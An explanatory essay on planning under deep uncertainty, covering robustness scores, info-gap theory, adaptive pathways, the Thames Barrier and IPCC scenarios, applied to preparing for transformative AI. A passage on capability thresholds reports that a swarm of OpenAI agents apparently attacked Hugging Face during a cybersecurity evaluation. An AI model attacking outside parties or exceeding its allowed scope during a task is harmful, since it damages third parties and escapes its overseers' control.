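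*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasts of artificial general intelligence, similarly recommends that decision-makers use forecasts to structure scenarios and not as "point estimates to optimize around". A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, notes that there are many probabilistic forecasts of AI timelines, but that its author has seen no computational exploratory modelling. It adds that software for RDM already exists.

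The model is probably harder to supply. Robalino and Lempert could discard combinations of inputs that failed to reproduce the energy markets of the 1990s, and the researchers in Los Angeles had 80 years of hourly sea-level readings from the port. An analyst studying how governments should prepare for transformative AI has no comparable record to check a model against. She could still run one under thousands of assumptions and learn which ones a plan depends on, but she would have to rely much more on her own judgement to decide which futures were plausible enough to include.

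## Do robustness scores put hidden weights on the futures?

When no plan does best under all the conditions an RDM analyst has found, she can rank the plans by a robustness score, usually the share of sampled futures in which each plan meets a target. Choosing the plan with the highest share is the most common form of robust satisficing. The analyst counts futures without explicitly assigning them probabilities, but her choice of which futures to sample can affect the ranking as a prior would.

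### One target, three samples

Suppose the funder wants a payoff of at least 8. Sprint and Hedge meet this target only if AI comes Early, when they yield 10 and 8, and Build meets it only in Late. The score for Sprint and Hedge is therefore the share of sampled futures in which AI arrives within five years, and Build's score is the remaining share.

One analyst samples arrival times evenly between six months and thirty years. Early, which covers arrivals within five years, takes up 4.5 of those 29.5 years, or 15%. A second analyst samples evenly on a logarithmic scale, so one to two years gets as many futures as ten to twenty. Early's share is then ln(5/0.5) / ln(30/0.5), or 56%. A third analyst's model takes as its input the speed of progress, defined as one divided by the years until arrival, and she samples speeds evenly. This gives Early a 92% share.

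| What the analyst samples evenly | Sprint and Hedge | Build |
|---|---|---|
| Years until arrival | 15% | 85% |
| Logarithm of the years | 56% | 44% |
| Speed of progress | 92% | 8% |

All three analysts cover the same range of dates and use the same payoffs and target. Changing the ends of the range can also change which plan ranks first. On the logarithmic scale, Build overtakes the other plans if the second analyst extends the range beyond 50 years.

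The sample would not matter if the target were 5, because Hedge meets that target in both futures and scores 100% however they are sampled. The weights can change the choice only when no single plan meets the target in every future where another plan does.

### From counting to a prior

Mogensen and Thorstad argue that the difficulty is general. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A planner who picks the best plan under her best-guess prior may pick one that would be disastrous under other priors that her evidence also allows.
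2. It can't be enough that some allowed prior counts against a plan, because that is true of almost any plan. If a government insisted on a policy that was best under every prior, it would presumably have to reject the carbon tax, the subsidy and the combination of the two.
3. So the complaint must be that the plan does badly under more priors, or in more futures, than a rival does.
4. To say "more", the planner needs a measure of how large each group of priors or futures is.
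5. Such a measure looks like a probability distribution, and if it treats all futures alike, it behaves like a uniform prior.

The history of robust satisficing supports the last step. Lempert has presented it as inspired by the domain criterion, Martin Starr's 1966 rule. Under Starr's rule, the chooser weights every possible prior equally and picks the plan that is best under the largest share of them. In the funder's case, Build is best under 60% of priors, Sprint under 29% and Hedge under 11%, so she would choose Build. Starr preferred his rule to Laplace's because he thought that relying on one set of probabilities made the choice too sensitive to those numbers. But his rule relies on a uniform distribution over priors, and he described it in terms of the probability that a randomly drawn prior would favour a given plan.

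Jonathan Rosenhead, Martin Elton and Shiv Gupta proposed another early measure of robustness in 1972, for the first step of a longer plan. They divided the number of acceptable end results still reachable after that step by the total number of acceptable end results. If seven of ten acceptable results are still reachable, the step's robustness is 0.7. They noted that their criterion is equivalent to Laplace's rule for someone who values every acceptable result at 1 and every other result at 0.

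The same translation works for the funder. If meeting the target is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, a plan's expected utility is the total probability of the futures in which it meets the target. If every sampled future gets equal weight, that probability is the plan's robustness score. So someone who gave Early a probability of 15% and cared only about the target would rank the plans as the first analyst did.

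These weights are more like a belief than the as-if prior behind minimax regret is. That prior shifted when the funder's Early payoffs tripled, but the weights in a sample don't depend on the payoffs, and the analyst fixes them before testing any plan.

### Can counting priors avoid the problem?

An analyst can count priors instead of futures, scoring each plan by the share of priors under which its expected payoff meets a target. If she spaces the funder's priors evenly from 0 to 1, a target of 8 gives Build 50%, Sprint 20% and Hedge almost 0%. A target of 5 gives Hedge 100%, Build 75% and Sprint 50%.

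Savage objected that anyone who can weight priors can average them into a single prior, and his objection applies to Starr's weights on priors. With two futures, equal weights on every probability from 0 to 1 average to 0.5 for each future. These are Laplace's equal weights, which Starr had hoped to improve on.

Mogensen and Thorstad reply that the averaging step assumes that one prior in the set is correct and that the funder doesn't know which. Many philosophers who defend sets of priors deny this. James Joyce, for example, holds that incomplete evidence calls for an equally incomplete opinion, which the whole set represents. On this view, the priors are not candidates for the truth, so the share of the set that favours a plan is not a probability that any member is right.

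They aren't sure how persuasive this is. RDM researchers often describe the odds as unknown, which suggests that correct odds exist. The reply also leaves the analyst to choose the measure. She could space the priors evenly by probability or by odds, and the shares would differ, much as they did for arrival times.

That reply doesn't work when a robustness score counts futures rather than priors. Transformative AI will arrive on one date or never, so the futures are competing candidates for the truth, and exactly one will turn out to be real. Mogensen and Thorstad say that the charge of hidden probabilities is "harder to evade" in this case. This case matters most in practice because RDM analysts count futures more often than priors.

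### A fixed target or a limit on regret

Despite these doubts, Mogensen and Thorstad think robust satisficing has an advantage over Starr's rule. They compare each prior to a voter. Each voter names only her favourite plan under Starr's rule, but robust satisficing has her approve every plan she finds good enough. The plan with the most approvals then wins.

Under Starr's rule, similar options can split the priors that favour them, as similar candidates split the vote when voters name only a favourite. Suppose the funder's staff replace Build with three versions of it, with payoffs of 0, 1.6 and 2.8 if AI comes Early and 14, 13.6 and 12.8 if it comes Late. Each version is best under 20% of priors, so Starr's rule now picks Sprint, which is still best under 29%. If each option is instead scored by the share of priors that give it an expected payoff of at least 8, the three versions score 43%,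 47% and 48% and Sprint scores 20%, so a version of Build still wins.

This protection disappears if "good enough" means low regret, as it usually does in RDM. Suppose the funder accepts any regret up to 8. Build passes in both futures until someone adds Crash to the list, which raises Build's regret in Early to 10 and makes it fail there. RAND's researchers have defended regret by arguing that decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish in hindsight compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think avoiding menu dependence matters much more, and recommend a fixed target.

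They add that if a runaway greenhouse effect made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every plan would have zero regret despite the catastrophe. This argument seems decisive for planners whose main aim is to avoid such a result. For other purposes, a fixed target discards a lot of information. It treats a payoff of 7.9 like a payoff of 0, and if the funder raised her target from 8 to 8.1, Hedge would no longer meet it in either future. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that voting methods without any threshold might be even better.

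### How much rankings change in practice

Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, tested the effect of sampling on a real river. In the Colorado River Basin, hundreds of rights-holders compete for limited water under a legal system of priorities. The researchers assessed how vulnerable these users were with four sets of futures:

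- an even sample centred on recent history
- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the distant past
- an even sample wide enough to span the other three

The ranking of users by robustness differed between the sets, and so did the factors that most affected their supply. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, the distribution of shortages also varied starkly. These differences matter for policy because planners use such results to decide what to monitor.

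The study also challenges the common practice of sampling each input independently. In the previous section's invented test, Build failed in 30 of 100 futures. In 12 of those, AI arrived within six years and institutions took eight or ten years to mature. Those combinations might be impossible if AI that was close to transformative helped people set up institutions faster. Without them, Build fails in 18 of 88 futures, or about 20%, even though the range of each input is unchanged.

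The same difficulty arises when a computer searches for robust plans. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios* examined how to manage reservoirs in Tanzania's Rufiji basin and found that plans optimised for robustness under one group of climate scenarios differed in important ways from plans optimised under another.

An analyst can also change the ranking by choosing a different score. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared ten scores on three planning problems. One was the water supply of southern Adelaide, with 72 plans and 125 futures. Another was the operation of Lake Como in Italy, with 19 plans and 28 futures. The last was flood protection on a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta, with 11 plans and 3,000 futures. For each pair of scores, the researchers calculated how often both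 ranked two plans the same way. These are some of the results:

| Pair of scores | Adelaide supply | Como flooding | Como irrigation | Rhine damage | Rhine casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Equal-weight average and maximin | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Minimax regret and shortfall below the plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |
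| Equal-weight average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

Peakedness measures the shape of a plan's results across futures, not how good they are. A plan that consistently does badly can score well on it, so it is not surprising that peakedness disagreed with the average. In Adelaide, maximin disagreed with the average mainly because many plans had zero reliability in their worst future, so maximin could not separate them.

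Equal weights and minimax regret agreed much more closely. So a planner who used minimax regret to avoid probabilities would often have ranked these plans much like one who weighted all the futures equally. But in Adelaide, where the two methods agreed on 95% of the 2,556 pairs of plans, they ordered about 130 pairs differently, and the best plan could be in one of those. The comparison also left out the share of futures in which a plan meets a target. McPhail and colleagues observe that this score can be very cautious or hardly cautious, depending on the target the user sets.

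Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, compared five robustness scores on policies for making Europe's energy system more sustainable. They recommend using several scores, and found it especially useful to report a policy's average performance separately from its spread. This shows where the scores disagree, but it doesn't settle which should count most.

### Info-gap theory

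The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a method that avoids counting futures. In his info-gap theory, the planner starts from a best estimate and asks how far it can be wrong before a plan misses its target:

robustness = the largest α such that the plan meets the target in every future within distance α of the estimate

Suppose the funder's best estimate is that transformative AI will arrive in 12 years. Build meets the target of 8 unless AI arrives within five years, so her estimate can be wrong by up to seven years before Build fails. Sprint and Hedge miss the target even if the estimate is right, so they have no robustness.

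The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap theory searches only near the estimate, which under severe uncertainty is likely to be badly wrong. For example, one plan might meet its target only if AI arrives between years 8 and 16, while another fails only if it arrives between years 13 and 14. From an estimate of 12 years, the first can tolerate an error of four years and the second an error of one, so info-gap theory ranks the first higher. But the first meets its target in 27% of the range from six months to thirty years, and the second in 97%. Sniedovich called the theory "voodoo decision theory" and showed that its robustness measure is mathematically a form of maximin, because a plan has to survive the worst future within the chosen distance.

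Ben-Haim replied that his method is not a worst-case analysis. Severe uncertainty often has no known limit, so searching for the worst possible outcome would not be useful. His planner decides what result would be good enough, then works out how much error in her estimate she can tolerate and still achieve it. Defenders of the method add that the estimate is the best she has, so it is useful to know whether the plan would still work if the estimate were far off.

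That is worth knowing, but it doesn't justify ranking plans by the answer. A planner who prefers the plan that works near the estimate needs some reason to think the truth is probably near it. If she has one, she is no longer deeply uncertain in the strict sense. Sniedovich's side can't rely on the 97% either, since that figure weights all years equally. McPhail and colleagues leave info-gap theory out of their comparison because it tests plans only around an expected future.

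The planner must also choose how to measure distance from the estimate. Suppose the estimate is that AI will take ten years, and one plan works if it takes more than five years while another works if it takes less than sixteen. If error is measured in years, the second plan is more robust, because it can tolerate an error of six years and the first only five. If error is measured in proportions, the first is more robust, because it still works when the estimate is off by a factor of 2, and the second only up to a factor of 1.6. Info-gap theory replaces the choice of how to sample with a choice of how to measure error. With several uncertain inputs, the planner also has to decide how large an error in one corresponds to a given error in another.

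### Scores that prompt questions

Many practitioners would accept much of this. Reed (2020), in *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery*, writes that analysts first treat futures as equally likely and later judge their likelihood with the people affected. He concludes from the Colorado work that there is "no strictly neutral way" to explore such problems, and that analysts should vary their samples just as they vary their assumptions. Lempert also leaves the final choice to the decision-makers.

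On this view, a score is meant to start a discussion. An 85% for Build should lead the funder to ask which futures make up the other 15%, and whether she finds them likely enough to worry about. Her answer can correct the weights implicit in the analyst's sample.

Mogensen and Thorstad doubt that anyone can cleanly separate framing a decision from making it, because an analyst needs some idea of a good decision to know which information to emphasise. The defence is weakest when a computer optimises plans for a robustness score, as in the Rufiji study. The weights then help determine which plans the decision-makers see, and discussing likelihood later can't bring back a plan that the search discarded.

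The defence works better for the funder, who can see all her plans and how each one does in both futures. With a target of 8, every sample leads to the same question of whether AI is more likely than not to arrive within five years. The analyst could ask her that directly, without giving her a score.

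## Can a plan that adapts as events unfold do without a forecast?

An adaptive plan can do without a forecast of when something will happen, but the planner still needs some idea of how much warning she will get. In the example so far, the funder must commit her whole budget today, so she has to consider whether AI will arrive within five years. She could instead do only what cannot wait, watch for signs of faster or slower progress, and switch plans when she sees them. Flood planners in Britain and the Netherlands work this way, as do AI companies that promise stronger safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things.

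### Drawing a map of pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines two older methods. The first is for working out which actions can follow which. The second starts from a basic plan and adds a system for monitoring and correcting it.

The combined method relies on tipping points, the conditions under which actions stop meeting the plan's objectives. Suppose a flood wall gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 50 centimetres. That takes 100 years if the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, and 50 years at 10 millimetres a year. Haasnoot and colleagues call the date when an action reaches its tipping point its sell-by date. The wall's sell-by date varies between futures, but its tipping point is 50 centimetres in all of them.

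The method has eight steps:

1. The planners define success by measurable targets and list the main uncertainties.
2. They simulate futures year by year with no new policy, to see when the present arrangements start to miss the targets.
3. They list actions that could close the gap.
4. They test each action in each future, estimate its sell-by date, and drop the actions that don't work.
5. They join actions into pathways, in which a new action takes over when the previous one reaches its tipping point.
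6. They choose a few preferred pathways, which may reflect different views of what matters.
7. They choose signposts, which are the things to monitor, and triggers, which are the values at which to act. They also prepare the responses.
8. They write a plan that separates what to do now, including anything that keeps later options open, from what can wait.

The fifth step produces a diagram like a metro map, with actions as lines and tipping points as the stations where a line ends. In one example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and the planners can then switch to any of four actions. Actions A and D meet the targets for the rest of the century in every scenario. Action B meets them for only about five years, after which the planners have to switch again. Action C meets them for the rest of the century in all but one scenario, where the planners would have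 to switch to another action. A scorecard beside the map compares the costs and side effects of the nine possible routes.

The map is useful even without probabilities, because it shows which first steps rule out later ones. Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water in dry periods. As the sea rises, the Dutch could prevent floods by letting the lake rise too, or by keeping it at its present level and pumping more water out. If they choose the pumps, they can no longer raise the lake to store extra water for droughts.

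The planners reintroduce probabilities when they estimate sell-by dates. These need only be "roughly right", such as 50 years on average, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. Analysts typically take the median or quartiles from a large set of simulated futures, so the estimates depend on how they sampled those futures, just as a robustness score does. For the lake, the estimates also depended on the assumption that climate and society would change at a steady pace. The method therefore involves a loose forecast, which the planners can correct as they go.

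### London's flood defences

The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, closes to keep storm tides out of London. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the estuary in 2012 that did not settle what should eventually replace or improve the barrier. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven options and sets a deadline of 2040 for choosing one:

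- upgrade the present barrier
- store flood water on four areas of marsh, and upgrade the barrier later
- build a new barrier with one set of gates, at either of two sites downstream
- build a new barrier with two sets of gates and locks for ships, at either site
- add a second set of gates and locks to the present barrier

In the meantime the Environment Agency and its partners maintain the defences and plan to raise the river walls in stages. They monitor the estuary every five years and update the plan every ten, according to the Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. If climate projections change, the deadlines may move, but the required wall heights stay the same. Because the plan relies on a measured condition instead of a date, the Agency can choose what to build correctly even if it misjudges when the sea will reach a given height.

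The first full review moved several of the dates, as the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* shows.

| | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise walls downstream of the barrier | by 2040 | by 2040 |
| Time allowed for planning that work | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Raise walls upstream of the barrier | by 2065 | by 2050 |
| Choose the long-term option | by 2050 | by 2040 |
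| Have that option working | by 2070 | by 2070 |

The sea was rising at the rates the original plan anticipated, according to the London Climate Change Partnership's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023). There was pressure to move the upstream date because the barrier was closing more often, which leaves less time for maintenance. Higher walls upstream would let the Agency leave the gates open for more tides. The date for choosing an option moved because planning and approval needed more time.

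The Environment Agency had already made a similar correction before it finished the first plan. Its *TE2100 Plan* (2012) records that, after reviewing costs and lead times again, it cut the middle phase from 35 years to 15 so that the major work could start sooner. The planners forecast sea level fairly well, but they twice had to revise their forecast of how long their own work would take.

They may have to bring the decision forward again. The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior officials had told ministers the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. A new one could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion. If it takes 30 years, a choice made in 2040 is just in time for 2070. To have a new barrier by 2060, the Agency would need to choose by 2030, and to have one by 2050, it would have needed to choose by 2020. These are officials'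 views as a newspaper reported them, and 30 years is the longest estimate. But even if building took only 15 years, a choice in 2040 would be too late for 2050.

PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* quotes the hydrologist Hannah Cloke, who would feel more comfortable with a decision before 2040. She points out that London got its first barrier 31 years after the North Sea flood that prompted it.

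The barrier also shows how hard it can be to interpret a signal. *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* (Rosanes) reports more than 221 closures since 1982, 50 of them in 2013–14, when tidal surges coincided with high river flows. It also reports an expectation that closures will reach 50 a year by 2035. If the Agency had made 50 closures in a year its trigger for starting a replacement, one unusual winter would have set it off two decades before such years were expected to become normal. Waiting for several such winters would make the signal more reliable but leave less time to build the replacement.

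### When the warning comes too late

An adaptive plan works only if the warning comes before the event by at least the time the response takes. Suppose the owners of the 50-centimetre wall need 30 years to build its replacement. If the sea rises by 5 millimetres a year, it will rise 15 centimetres while they build, so they must start when it has risen 35. At 10 millimetres a year they must start at 20:

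trigger level = tipping point − (rate of rise × response time)

If they set the trigger at 35 centimetres and the sea then rises at the faster rate, they will have 15 years instead of 30. So even a trigger defined only by height depends on an assumption about how fast the sea will rise. This is manageable for the sea because tide gauges show how fast it has been rising, although the rate can increase.

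Other events give no such gradual warning. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, and the response takes L years to prepare, the chance that the event comes before the response is ready is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>L</sup>

For a response that takes three years, this is 27% if the yearly chance is 10%, and 9% if the yearly chance is 3%.

| Yearly chance of the event | Response takes 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
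|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | 9% | 26% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 97% |

These figures assume that the planner starts preparing today. If she waits for a trigger, the relevant figure is the event's yearly chance after the trigger, which is probably higher because a good trigger goes off when the event has become likely. Suppose the yearly chance is 3% before the trigger and 30% after it. A planner who starts a three-year response at the trigger then has a 66% chance of being too late.

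She doesn't need to know the rate precisely. If she accepts a 10% chance of being late, a three-year response is fast enough as long as the yearly chance stays below about 3.5%. If she cuts the response to one year, the yearly chance can be as high as 10%. Spending money on a faster response therefore partly substitutes for knowing the odds.

The funder would not need the rate if she had a signal that always came more than three years ahead. But she would need a reason to trust the signal, usually a record of past cases in which it came early enough. Nobody has such a record for transformative AI, and if the philosopher Toby Ord is right that uncertainty about timelines will not resolve in time, she can't count on a clear signal at all.

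### What it costs to keep options open

Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. Suppose the funder can hold her money until a signal shows which future she is in, and then choose Sprint or Build. If the delay lowers her score by one point, this plan, Wait, scores 9 if AI comes Early and 13 if it comes Late. Hedge scores 8 and 5, so Wait does better in both futures and she can drop Hedge without considering probabilities.

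Build is harder to rule out, because it scores 14 in Late. Choosing Wait over Build gains 7 points in Early and loses 1 in Late, so Wait has the higher expected payoff if the probability of Early is above 1/8. If the delay took away 3 points instead of 1 in both futures, that probability would have to be above 3/8. As long as the delay takes away few points, having the option to wait means she can decide with a much vaguer view of timelines than she needed before.

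The signal also has to arrive in time. Suppose that in half of the cases where AI comes Early, it arrives too late and she gets nothing. Wait then averages 4.5 in Early, so it no longer beats Hedge in both futures, and it beats Build only if the probability of Early is above about 29%. The 4.5 depends on her estimate of how often the signal would come in time. She has replaced a forecast of when AI will arrive with a forecast of how much warning she will get, which may or may not be easier to make.

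To keep its options open in London, the Environment Agency needs rights to the land for every option until it chooses one, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The areas it is considering for a new barrier cover 4 square kilometres at Long Reach and 7 at Gravesend Reach, though the barrier itself would need less. The Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of the whole programme from 2023 to 2100 at about £16.2 billion, including securing land.

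Whether waiting is worthwhile depends on how differently the options would perform. The Environment Agency finds that four of the seven options have very similar balances of costs and benefits. If that were true in every future, it would gain little by waiting to find out which was best. The case for waiting is stronger for the barriers with locks. The Agency cannot justify them on current projections of sea level but expects to need one by 2120, so faster sea-level rise could change which option it should build first.

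Making a plan flexible doesn't remove the usual drawback of robustness either. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, used a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake that can tip permanently into a polluted state. They compared fixed schedules with rules that adjust the amount every year or every ten years. The adaptive rules were more robust, but they didn't reduce what the planner gives up in a particular future by choosing a robust plan.

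### Capability thresholds as triggers

Some AI companies have written frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do instead of to a date. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, required safeguards before release for models that reached its High level of dangerous capability, and during development as well for those that reached Critical. A company can make such a commitment without any view on when a model will reach either level, much as the Thames planners can set the height of a wall without knowing when the sea will reach it. But the company still has to have the safeguards ready when a model crosses the threshold.

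OpenAI had little time between thresholds in 2026. In February, its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated a launch as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at that level. The Critical designation came about seven months after the first High launch and less than four weeks after the public warning.

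As part of its response, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls, paused some training for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Flood planners can't stop the sea from rising while they build, but a company approaches the threshold through its own work, so it can give itself more time by pausing. If it is willing to pause until the safeguards are ready, it doesn't need to know how fast its models would otherwise improve.

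A pause helps only if the company recognises the danger in time. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded that a swarm of its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in mid-July. That was more than three weeks before the warning about Astra. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. Companies use such evaluations to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, so in this case checking the signpost did harm before anyone had announced that the trigger was near.

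A company also has to keep its promise to stop. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic does still pause some work. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But outsiders can rely less on a pause that a company chooses at the time than on one it has promised in advance.

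A company that kept the old pledge could take as long as it needed to finish its safeguards, however quickly its models were improving. Without the pledge, competitors partly determine how long the company has, so it must start work on safeguards early enough to keep up with them. To decide when to start, it needs at least a rough estimate of how fast its competitors are moving.

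## How have plans made with and without probabilities fared?

The record doesn't clearly favour planning with or without probabilities. When climate scientists published scenarios without probabilities, many readers supplied their own, often badly. Plans fitted closely to one distribution have done poorly when that distribution was wrong, though the evidence comes mostly from simulations. In finance, where researchers can test plans on decades of returns, dividing money equally among assets has been hard to beat.

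### Climate scenarios without probabilities

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, which set out 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the twenty-first century. The modellers started from four storylines about population, the economy and technology, and used six computer models to quantify them. They left out only outlying "surprise" or "disaster" scenarios, and gave the rest no probabilities. With these scenarios, the IPCC projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the century, but couldn't say which part of the range was most likely. The top of its previous range had been 3.5 °C, so people wanted to know how seriously to take the new figure.

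In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, the climatologist Stephen Schneider (2001) objected that people who want to combat warming must first assess how likely it is. He expected that without probabilities from experts, users would pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Two of the scenarios' designers, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), replied two months later in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should research all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. They argued that natural scientists get probabilities by repeating measurements and counting results, which nobody can do for the future of a society.

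That argument works only against probabilities that are frequencies. Ramsey's method of measuring belief by betting prices needs no repeated cases. Elsewhere, in a part of its 2001 assessment headed *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, the IPCC accepted that subjective judgements of likelihood are unavoidable for many of the outcomes that people might consider dangerous.

A better reason to hesitate before assigning probabilities to emissions is that they depend partly on how governments respond to the forecast. If the IPCC had called high emissions likely, governments might have cut them and made the forecast wrong. This matters a great deal to governments negotiating a climate treaty, because their decisions help determine emissions, but less to a port deciding how high to build a wall, because the port has almost no influence on global emissions.

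Some researchers estimated probabilities anyway. According to the IPCC's 2007 volume on mitigation, Reilly and colleagues gave a 90% range of 1.1 to 4.5 °C for the century's warming, while Wigley and Raper gave 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Wigley and Raper treated 35 emissions scenarios as equally likely, one of the two habits Schneider had warned about. The IPCC's lead authors held that no method of assigning probabilities to a hundred-year forecast was accepted widely enough to pass their review.

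The IPCC's 2007 assessment compromised by giving probabilities for warming under each of six emissions scenarios but not for the scenarios themselves. The likely range of warming by the 2090s was 1.1 to 2.9 °C for the lowest scenario and 2.4 to 6.4 °C for the highest. A planner had to choose a scenario herself before she could use these ranges.

In *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading* (2020), Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters described how people used RCP8.5, the highest in a set of emissions scenarios, which leads to nearly 5 °C of warming by 2100. Its designers meant it to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, but researchers, policymakers and journalists widely presented it as what would happen without new climate policies. To reach its emissions, the world would generally have to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters asked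 scientists to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one and to say how likely each scenario is. Other climate researchers replied that a single set of best-estimate probabilities could make decision-makers falsely certain, and that decision-makers might have to make costly adjustments if the world turned out differently.

*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* responds to the request by comparing the scenarios with probabilistic simulations from four models that combine climate and economics. It rates the successor to RCP8.5 as unlikely for the second half of the century. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who are designing scenarios for the next round of climate-model experiments, have dropped emissions that high as implausible, because renewable energy has become cheap and governments have adopted climate policies. They don't put probabilities on the remaining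 scenarios.

As Schneider predicted, readers supplied their own probabilities, and those who took RCP8.5 for the normal course of events supplied poor ones. This is good evidence that people can't use a list of futures without a rough sense of the odds. It is weaker evidence that they need a distribution, since a note that RCP8.5 was much less likely than the others would have prevented most of the confusion. It is also unclear whether probabilities written in 2000 would have been any good, because getting them right would have required foreseeing how cheap solar power would become.

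### One distribution or several?

Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?* (2004) that the answer depends on how the planner works. A planner who starts from global projections and works down to local damage needs to know how likely the projections are. But a planner who starts from what already makes a community vulnerable, such as poor housing or a weak water system, can get a good deal done without probabilities. They also thought any probabilities for future climate would be subjective and provisional.

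They also argued, as the IPCC's mitigation volume reports, that any exact path of emissions has a probability of practically zero because it is one of infinitely many. But if each listed scenario stands for a cluster of similar paths, people can judge one cluster more likely than another. They can then rank the scenarios without a full distribution over everything that might happen.

IPCC (2007), the volume on impacts, reports many new studies with probabilities for warming, crop yields, river flows and coral bleaching. One found that disagreement between global climate models was the largest source of uncertainty about low flows in the Thames. But all the methods for putting probabilities on emissions still relied on someone's judgement about how to weight the outcomes. One side wanted experts to do the weighting, because they have techniques for controlling known biases. The other side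 thought the experts' numbers might misrepresent what people actually knew.

Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, make the case against agreed probabilities in more detail. They say a probability can be used to state a fact about the world, for instance that one amount of warming is less likely than another. It can also be used to summarise an argument, as when an analyst reports that policy A beats policy B under any distribution that puts more weight above a given threshold than below it. They worry that decision-makers will mistake the second use for the first. They also expect decision-makers to find most credible whichever expert distribution fits their own values, so an official distribution may not settle disagreements as intended.

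In *Is It Ethical to Use a Single Probability Density Function?* (2013), Lempert, David Groves and Jordan Fischbach argue that a single distribution can mislead the people it is meant to inform. As an invented example, suppose one group of experts puts the yearly chance of a flood at 0.5%, another puts it at 5%, and a flood would do $100 million of damage. A levee costs $1.5 million a year and prevents all the damage. Flood-proofing the buildings costs $0.2 million a year and prevents half. The table gives the expected yearly saving after costs, in millions of dollars.

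| Plan | First group (0.5%) | Second group (5%) | Average (2.75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levee | −1.0 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| Flood-proofing | 0.05 | 2.3 | 1.175 |

An analyst who averages the two groups will recommend the levee by a small margin. Residents who see only the last column won't learn that the levee wastes $1 million a year if the first group is right, or that flood-proofing at least pays for itself whichever group is right. Some of them might gladly give up $75,000 a year on average for that assurance, but the analyst has made the choice for them by averaging.

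This is a good argument for showing people all three columns, but it doesn't show that the analyst was wrong to calculate the last one. A careful Bayesian would report how the answer changes with the prior. The ethical fault is hiding a disagreement, which an analyst can also do with a robustness score.

Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is in many respects more subjective than starting from a forecast, because the analysts choose the models, the ranges and the plans to compare. They think forecasts are probably more useful where science can set firm limits on a problem, or where there are few ways to hedge against several dangers at once. Smith and Stern (2011) take a similar position on climate policy. They accept that an expected-utility analysis isn't possible without relevant probabilities, but argue that policymakers can still act rationally by managing the risks.

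### A town beside a lake

Simulations let analysts compare plans directly by applying them to the same future. Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, compared optimal, precautionary and robust plans for a small town beside a clear lake. Development benefits the town but sends phosphorus into the water. Above some unknown concentration, the lake starts to recycle phosphorus and may turn cloudy permanently.

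The model for each year is simple:

next year's concentration = 0.2 × this year's + natural inflow + the town's pollution

Once the concentration reaches the threshold, the lake adds another 0.25 a year by itself. The town gains 1 for each unit of pollution it allows and loses 10 for each year the lake is cloudy. The town can measure the threshold accurately only when the concentration is close to it.

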